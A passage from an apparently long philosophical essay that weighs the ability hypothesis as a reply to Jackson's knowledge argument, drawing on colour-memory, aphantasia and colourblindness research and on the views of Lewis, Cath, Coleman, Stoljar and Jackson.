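Montero treats colour as the easy case, since most people say they can call to mind how red looks. Experiments on colour memory test how precisely they can do this. In *Why some colors appear more memorable than others*, Gi-Yeul Bae and colleagues (2015) had people reproduce a colour either while it was in view or after a short delay. When people worked from memory, their answers shifted away from the boundaries between colour categories and towards the centres. For example, they tended to reproduce a greenish blue as a more typical blue. The same pattern appeared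 when the colour was still in view, and the delay made it stronger. Bae and colleagues explain this by supposing that people represent both a category, such as blue, and a particular value within it.

After longer storage, too, people remember more of a colour than its name. Timothy Brady and colleagues (2013), in *Visual long-term memory has the same limit on fidelity as visual working memory*, showed people pictures of everyday objects in random colours and later asked them to reproduce the colours. People forgot some colours altogether, but they reproduced the ones they remembered about as precisely as people do when they hold several colours in mind for a moment.

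These results match what philosophers have said about exact shades. A memory made up of a category and an imprecise value is coarse in the same way as Chalmers's standing concepts. It is also wrong in a predictable direction, as one might expect of a belief that relies on general knowledge to fill in detail. But a template could also drift towards typical blue, so we can't tell from the errors whether the memory is a belief.

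These results also call for caution because the experiments test whether someone remembers which colour a particular thing had. A person who can't remember whether the mug in the picture was teal may still know what it is like to see teal. And people who choose their answer from a range of colours on a screen can rely on recognising the right one, so a good score doesn't show that they could have pictured it without seeing it.

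### Colour without images

People with aphantasia, whose voluntary visual imagery is faint or absent, provide a natural test of Nemirow's version of the ability hypothesis. If he is right, a woman with aphantasia doesn't know what red looks like when she isn't seeing anything red.

Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying aphantasia through drawing*, asked 61 people with aphantasia, and others with ordinary imagery, to study photographs of scenes and draw them from memory. Those with aphantasia drew fewer objects, used less colour and relied more on written labels. But they placed objects as accurately as the others and made fewer mistakes, such as adding objects that hadn't been there. When both groups copied the photographs directly, the differences disappeared, so they weren't due to poor drawing or sight.

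Jianghao Liu and Paolo Bartolomeo (2023), in *Probing the unimaginable*, compared 44 people with aphantasia with 42 who had ordinary imagery and 31 whose imagery was unusually vivid. The tests included questions about the colours and shapes of familiar things, which people would normally answer by picturing those things. The people with aphantasia were as accurate as the others but took longer. Visual recognition also seems largely intact in aphantasia. Cath cites a study by Merlin Monzel and colleagues that found only small deficits and no special difficulty with faces.

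It was unclear earlier whether Mary could use her knowledge of how red looks as a premise without picturing red. People with aphantasia apparently do something similar when they answer questions about colour correctly but report no image. If so, they have stored more than an ability to produce images, and people can probably recall a colour without picturing it or seeing it again. This supports the factual view against Nemirow. It is less of a problem for Lewis, because he can appeal to the ability of people with aphantasia to recognise colours.

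However, people with aphantasia might have images they aren't aware of, or they might answer from facts they have heard or read. Someone who has heard that limes are green and lemons are yellow can say which is closer in colour to grass without knowing what either looks like. People who have lost colour vision, or never had it, show how much a person can answer from such facts.

### Colour facts without colour

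*The Case of the Colorblind Painter* (Oliver Sacks and Robert Wasserman, 1987) describes an artist, Jonathan I., who lost all colour vision after a car accident at sixty-five. He still knew precisely what colours things were, including those in his favourite paintings, and could even give the numbers of shades from a printer's colour chart he had used for years. But he could no longer picture colours, and he stopped dreaming in them.

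Jonathan I. kept more true beliefs about colour than most people have, but he lost the abilities to imagine and recognise it. If it seems wrong to say that he still knew what seeing red is like, then such beliefs aren't enough, and Lewis was right that the abilities matter. Cath's version of the factual view also implies that he no longer knew, because he couldn't use his beliefs to imagine or recognise red. But a defender of Alter could compare the painter to John in his hospital bed and say that the injury had only cut him off from what he knew. Jonathan I. didn't get his colour vision back, so nobody could check whether red would have looked familiar.

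Other patients lose colour vision but keep colour imagery. In 1997, Bartolomeo and colleagues described a woman who could no longer see colours properly after brain damage but did well on tests of imagining them. She resembles the people in Nanay's argument who went blind late in life, and it seems natural to say that she still knew what red looks like. The two patients suggest that colour imagery can survive the loss of colour vision but doesn't always do so. They also count against the view that knowing what red looks like requires currently being able to see it.

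People blind from birth have no past experience of seeing colour. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations, even for unfamiliar imaginary objects.

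So people can draw sensible conclusions about colour, and explain them, without ever having seen it. This supports Grzankowski and Tye's claim that Mary can share other people's concept of red before she leaves her room. It also weakens the evidence from aphantasia, since a correct answer about colour need not come from a memory of how it looks. Better evidence would come from a question whose answer nobody has probably put into words, such as which of two very similar reds matches a particular friend's front door.

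### Five people who saw a new colour

In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, James Fong and colleagues (2025) used lasers to show people a new colour, a little as the surgeons in Jackson's story showed people Fred's colour. The human eye has three kinds of cone cell, and ordinary light that stimulates the middle kind always stimulates at least one of the others too. The researchers mapped the cones in a small patch of the retina and aimed tiny doses of laser light at the middle kind alone. Some light still leaked to neighbouring cells, but the five participants saw a colour outside the normal human range, which the researchers named "olo".

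The participants described olo as a blue-green of unprecedented saturation. Even the purest ordinary blue-green light looked pale beside it, and they could match the two only by adding white to olo. The match is stronger evidence than the description because it doesn't depend on how anyone uses the word "saturated".

Afterwards the five could repeat the description of olo they had given the researchers, but so can anyone who has read it. If the five know something about olo that their readers don't, the description doesn't contain it. The readers aren't quite in Mary's position, though, because they have seen teal and can try to picture a purer version of it, much as Martha pictures cherry red. On Lee's view, they may therefore know roughly what seeing olo is like.

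The experiments tested what people could see and match while the lasers were on, not what they remembered later. A follow-up could bring the five participants back after a month and show them olo and a slightly paler blue-green in random order. If they couldn't say which was olo, it would be like Tye's red17, a colour they knew exactly only while they were looking at it. If they could, they would have kept something more exact than their description of it, though Lewis would call it an ability and his opponents would call it a belief about how olo looks.

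## Whether a new ability answers the knowledge argument

Suppose Lewis is right that what Mary keeps after seeing the tomato is an ability to imagine, remember and recognise red. It doesn't follow that she learned no fact, or that Jackson's argument fails. Knowing how to imagine red might itself be knowledge of a fact, or Mary might have had to learn a fact to gain the ability. She might also have learned a fact when she saw the tomato and kept only the ability.

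### Whether know-how is knowledge of a fact

Lewis said that knowing what an experience is like is knowing-how and not knowing-that. In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing-how is a kind of knowing-that. Their argument, like Lycan's, comes from grammar. "Mary knows how to ride a bicycle", like "Mary knows where to find a dollar", means that she knows an answer to a question. In the bicycle case, the answer is that a certain way of riding is a way for her to do it. In *Know How* (2011), Stanley likewise says that someone who learns to swim learns a fact, the answer to the question "How could you swim?"

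But a woman can point at a passing cyclist, correctly believe that *that* is a way for her to ride, and still fall off when she tries. Stanley and Williamson reply that she must also think of the way practically, or "under a practical mode of presentation". This is roughly the way a cyclist thinks of it when she rides, and not the way a physiologist does when he describes her movements. On their account, Mary knows how to imagine red if and only if:

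- there is some way of imagining red that she knows to be a way for her to do it; and
- she thinks of that way practically.

They concluded that Lewis was wrong, because even if Mary gains only know-how, she gains factual knowledge.

However, this fact is about how Mary can imagine red, while Jackson needs a fact about what other people's experiences are like. A physicalist will also say that her way of imagining red is a brain process that her textbooks described.

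Cath (2009), in *The Ability Hypothesis and the New Knowledge-how*, uses this point to rebuild the ability reply. In her room, Mary could know in scientific terms that a certain process is a way for her to imagine red. After seeing the tomato, she knows the same fact in a practical way. This is a new state of factual knowledge but not knowledge of a new fact, and only a new fact would threaten physicalism. Cath can therefore accept all ten of Lycan's arguments that Mary's new knowledge is factual.

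This makes the ability reply a version of the old-fact reply, and so exposes it to the objection that people never learn an old fact in a new way without also learning a new fact. Cath answers with Lewis's example of two gods who know every truth about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which he is. If one found out, he would know more than before without learning a new truth about the world. Chalmers agrees that self-knowledge of this kind is an exception. Cath suggests that practical knowledge may be another, since Stanley and Williamson modelled their account of it partly on self-knowledge. That may be right, but the example concerns self-knowledge and doesn't establish that practical knowledge is also an exception.

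Cath doesn't commit himself to Stanley and Williamson's account either, and he has given examples against it elsewhere. In one, Charlie learns how to change a light bulb from a book. Its disgruntled author had filled it with false instructions, but a computer error at the printers put the right ones into Charlie's copy alone. Charlie seems to know how to change a bulb, though his belief about how to do it is true only by luck and so doesn't seem to be knowledge.

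A simpler response is to stop talking about know-how and say only that Mary gains abilities. Stanley and Williamson reject this. They argue that people imagine red intentionally, and that anyone who can do something intentionally knows how to do it. They ask why Mary couldn't imagine red in her room if she already had the know-how there. This question is awkward for them because they also hold that a pianist who has lost both arms still knows how to play. Alter doubts that the response answers the main objection to the ability hypothesis. In his example, John loses the abilities while in hospital but seems to keep the knowledge, which is equally a problem for Lewis whether or not Lewis calls the abilities know-how.

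Stoljar nevertheless thinks that Lewis should drop know-how, because it leads to a dilemma. If knowing how to imagine red is knowing some fact, either Mary knew that fact in her room or she didn't. If she didn't, she learns a fact on leaving. Lewis could say that this fact doesn't distinguish one possible world from another, but he was scathing about replies to Jackson that rely on such facts. If she did know it, she gains an ability but no know-how, and Lewis has to explain why she seems to have gained knowledge.

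Stoljar takes the second option, on which Lewis can still count the ability as knowing the experience itself. He finds some support in a footnote where Lewis wrote that "what experience E is like" refers to E itself. The proposal also fits the way people talk about knowing a face or a tune. But Mary used to wonder what seeing red is like, and on this proposal her new ability doesn't by itself answer that question.

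So Lewis can keep his reply even if know-how is knowledge of facts, but he has to concede something. He can follow Cath and accept that Mary knows an old fact in a new way, or follow Stoljar and give up the comparison with knowing how to ride a bicycle.

### Whether the abilities depend on knowing already

That comparison has done a lot of work for the ability hypothesis, because nobody thinks that a cyclist has discovered a fact that the books left out. Lewis gave the example of using chopsticks, Nemirow of wiggling one's ears, and the philosopher D. H. Mellor of riding a bicycle. Coleman, in *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten*, divides the reply based on these examples into three claims:

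1. What Mary gains is a set of abilities.
2. Her abilities are relevantly like riding a bicycle or using chopsticks.
3. People gain abilities of that sort without learning any new fact.

Coleman grants the first two for the sake of argument and attacks the third. A beginner falls off her bicycle until she learns how it feels to be upright and to start toppling. She matches these feelings to what the bicycle is doing, and soon she can correct a wobble without looking down. People learn chopsticks by getting used to how they feel in the hand when held correctly. Even a skilled ear-wiggler practises in front of a mirror until she can feel that her ears are moving in circles. In each case, Coleman argues, lessons aren't enough because the learner has to find out what certain sensations are like.

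If Coleman is right, the example of the cyclist can't help show that Mary learns no fact, because the cyclist had to learn the same sort of thing as Mary. We would have to decide whether Mary learns a fact before we could say whether the cyclist does. Coleman doesn't claim that either does.

Gertler (1999), in *A defense of the knowledge argument*, argues against what she considers the best version of the ability hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this version identifies Mary's knowledge with the ability to recognise experiences of red by how they feel, but Gertler thinks the knowledge explains that ability. Howell (2007) argues that the ability reply and several others ultimately amount to the claim that Mary becomes acquainted with red. In his view, this concedes the main premise of a knowledge argument against objectivism, roughly the view that an objective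 account of the world could be complete.

A defender of Lewis can reply that the cyclist may be like the man who ate his curry during a quarrel. She has to respond to sensations of balance, but she might do so without knowing what they are like. Coleman says that experienced riders monitor these sensations only in the background. He dismisses the example of a robot that rides without feeling anything, because Mary is human and gains her abilities as humans do. That is fair, but it doesn't show that humans need to *know* how balancing feels, as well as feel it, before they can ride.

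The same reply applies to Mary. Everyone agrees that she normally has to see red before she can imagine it. On Lewis's view, seeing red leaves a template in her brain, and the template gives her the ability without her having to learn anything first. Coleman's argument requires some knowledge to come between the experience and the ability. The fact that people can't gain the ability from lessons doesn't show that there is such knowledge.

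Coleman also concedes less to Lewis than he seems to. Lewis thought that knowing what red is like is just having the abilities. If so, the abilities can't depend on that knowledge, because they would then depend on themselves. So Coleman can't grant the first claim as Lewis meant it, only that Mary gains nothing except abilities and whatever they depend on, which may include knowledge of a fact.

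Gertler's point is harder to answer. It is natural to say that Mary recognises red *because* she knows what it is like, and this sounds more informative than saying that a man can swim because he knows how. That is also a natural thing to say, but a follower of Ryle would regard it as saying the same thing twice.

Stoljar finds a bolder answer in a paper that Lewis published in 1995. Lewis held there that, according to common sense, anyone who has an experience knows its essence, or exactly what it is, and this knowledge gives her the abilities to imagine and recognise it. A physicalist has to reject this idea, because if the essence of pain is a brain state, plenty of people have had pains without knowing their essence. Lewis thought that a state could still deserve to be called an experience if it fitted most of what people ordinarily believe about experiences. He can therefore agree with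 Coleman and Gertler that people ordinarily think the knowledge comes first, but hold that this ordinary view is wrong.

This is consistent, though Stoljar doubts that common sense includes anything so strong. It also makes the ability hypothesis less attractive, because Lewis would be recommending a slight change in what people mean when they say that the woman with the broken arm knows what the pain was like, rather than describing what they already mean.

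### What Mary learns as she looks

Lewis accepted that some abilities depend entirely on information, such as the ability to open a combination lock. Suppose a bank clerk reads the combination to the vault on his first morning and opens it every day for twenty years. By the end he opens it by habit and can no longer recall the numbers. He has kept only the skill, but that doesn't show that he learned no fact on that first morning.

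The same is true of Mary. Jackson's second premise is about what she learns when she leaves the room. An account of what she knows at lunch, however good, doesn't show what she learned when she saw the tomato. She may have gained only the ability, or she may also have gained a belief as exact as her experience and lost it by lunch.

A physicalist therefore has to explain that moment too, and could say that Mary gains the abilities while she is looking. Coleman thinks this is plausible even for the exact shade red17. But gaining an ability while looking doesn't prevent her from also learning a fact then.

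He could instead accept, as Tye did in 2000, that Mary learns an old fact in a new way while she looks. But then his answer to Jackson depends entirely on the old-fact reply, and the abilities explain only how she remembers.

A follower of Lewis can accept that Mary learns some facts. Janet Levin pointed out that people who see an unfamiliar colour seem to learn which other colours it resembles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tye answered that this is compatible with the ability hypothesis, as long as people could have learned the same facts another way, such as from a book.

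Stoljar raises the more serious objection that Jackson's argument doesn't depend on Mary having a new experience. Suppose Marianna, after seeing the four slides, has all of Lewis's abilities for each of their colours. When she finds out which colour matches the sky, which she seems not to have known from her physical knowledge, she gains no new ability to imagine or recognise a colour. Stoljar concludes that the ability hypothesis doesn't address cases like this.

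Lewis could suggest that Marianna use a brain scanner. She could picture each colour in turn and see which one puts her brain into the state that the sky produces in other people. From the scanner she would learn a fact about herself, which brain state she was in as she pictured blue, and she could get the rest from her textbooks. This would satisfy a physicalist, who thinks that people in the same brain state must have the same experience. A dualist would say that she has relied on a further fact about the world, that this brain state goes with that experience. So they still disagree about whether Marianna's discovery is only about herself, and the abilities don't help settle it.

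### What "no information" was meant to exclude

Lewis could accept that Marianna learns something about herself. By "information" he meant the exclusion of possible worlds, so on Schwarz's reading he could also accept that Mary gains self-locating knowledge, like a god who finds out which mountain is his. While looking at the tomato, she can know that *this* is an experience of red and wonder for the first time whether other people have this experience too.

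Participants in the discussion below Schwarz's post express this by distinguishing centred from uncentred possibilities. An uncentred possibility is a whole possible world, and a centred one is a world plus a particular person and time in it, which the thinker takes to be "me" and "now". When John, who thought he was in Venice, finds out that he is in Amsterdam, he rules out a centred possibility. He need not rule out any world, since he already knew where everyone was, including John. Lewis accepted that Mary could rule out centred possibilities, but not uncentred ones.

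Schwarz concluded that a critic who grants that the knowledge and the abilities always go together must show that nobody could gain the abilities without ruling out a possible world. A reader objected that the critic need only show that Mary rules one out, even if other people could gain the abilities without doing so. Schwarz agreed that a dualist could argue this way.

This exchange shows that Mary's new abilities do not by themselves answer the knowledge argument. Lewis could be right that knowing what red is like is having certain abilities, and Mary could still discover something non-physical about the world when she gains them. To rule this out, Lewis relied on his case against phenomenal information, which rests partly on physicalism. Mellor's position also shows that someone can accept the ability hypothesis and reject physicalism. He identified knowing what an experience is like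 with the ability to imagine it, and compared it to knowing how to ride a bicycle, but Coleman notes that he was not a physicalist.

Still, the hypothesis somewhat weakens Jackson's argument. His main evidence that Mary learns a new fact is that she seems to make progress when she sees the tomato. If new abilities and self-locating knowledge would create that appearance even if she learned no new fact, the appearance is weaker evidence that her textbooks left a fact out.

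### Jackson's later answer

In *Mind and Illusion*, Jackson defends physicalism and tries to find the mistake in his earlier knowledge argument. He doesn't accept the old-fact reply. He thinks that if physicalism is true, every truth about experience must follow by reasoning alone from the physical truths, as the temperature of a gas follows from the behaviour of its molecules. So he has to explain how someone could, in principle, deduce what seeing red is like.

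Jackson's explanation is that experiences represent the world. When you see a tomato, your experience represents something red and round in front of you. Roundness is a property the experience represents the tomato as having, not a property of the experience itself, and Jackson says the same of redness. Defenders of the knowledge argument, once including Jackson, had treated redness as a property of the experience, one that Mary first encounters when she leaves her room. On his new view there is no such property. If the redness we seem to see can't be physical, a physicalist can say that experience represents it but nothing has it, just as people can believe in fairies although there are none.

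Jackson also explains why redness seems non-physical. He mentions a theory that colour vision evolved to help animals find food, by detecting complicated optical differences between edible things and the surrounding forest. People notice these differences at a glance, as they notice shapes, so they take them for simple features of surfaces. No physical property of a surface is like that, so people conclude that colour is non-physical.

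But a man with his eyes shut can also believe that there is a tomato in front of him, and his belief doesn't feel like seeing one. Jackson lists five features that distinguish sensory experience:

- It represents a great deal at once, such as colour, shape, position and movement.
- Its parts are inseparable, so that nobody can see a thing's colour without seeing some shape or extent.
- It represents things immediately, not by way of something else such as marks on paper.
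- It represents things as acting on the person who perceives them.
- It has a distinctive role in changing what the person believes.

If a state has all of these, he thinks, "we get the phenomenology for free".

On this account, Mary enters a new kind of representational state when she sees the tomato. She is mistaken if she thinks she has learned something new about the world. Knowing what it is like to be in the state is being able to recognise, remember and imagine it, as Lewis and Nemirow said. Jackson adds that he can't see how anyone could have known Lewis and Nemirow were right without this theory of experience.

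The remark is telling because the theory explains what the abilities don't, namely what happens to Mary while she is looking at the tomato and why she learns no new fact about the world then. The theory also offers a reply to Coleman and Gertler. If experiences of red have no special quality, Mary's abilities can't depend on her first getting to know that quality.

The theory still has trouble with Jackson's original point about other people. Mary in her room seems not to know how tomatoes look to them. That is a fact about how their experiences represent tomatoes, even if no tomato is really that way. Similarly, there are no fairies, but there are facts about what believers in fairies believe, and someone who didn't know what fairies were supposed to be like wouldn't know some of those facts.

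Jackson has to say that Mary could work out what redness is from a complete physical account of how experiences represent things. He expects such an account to mention causes, correlations and evolutionary history, and admits that it will be hard to find. He calls the lingering feeling that it would leave out the redness "nothing more than a hangover" from his old mistake. But someone can accept that redness is only a property that experiences represent things as having, and still doubt that Mary could identify that property from causes and correlations.

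Gertler (2019), in *Acquaintance, parsimony, and epiphenomenalism*, reports that some physicalists and most dualists think the knowledge Mary gains requires direct acquaintance with how red feels. They disagree about whether it includes a fact that physics leaves out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates several claims that Jackson's argument needs, including that Mary gains information and not just an ability or acquaintance, that the information is new, and that she couldn't have deduced it.

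| What Mary keeps | Does she learn a fact? | Must the fact be non-physical? | Which claim does the account deny? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities that aren't factual knowledge (Lewis) | Not one that rules out a possible world | No | That she gains information |
| Know-how that is factual knowledge (Cath) | Yes, an old one in a practical way | No | That the information is new |
| Abilities concerning a representational state (Jackson's later view) | Not a new one about the world | No | That she couldn't have deduced what seeing red is like |
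| Acquaintance, or what remains of it (Conee) | No | No | That she gains information |
| A belief about a fact she already knew in scientific terms | Yes, an old one under a new concept | No | That the information is new |
| A belief about a fact her textbooks left out | Yes, a new one | Yes | None |
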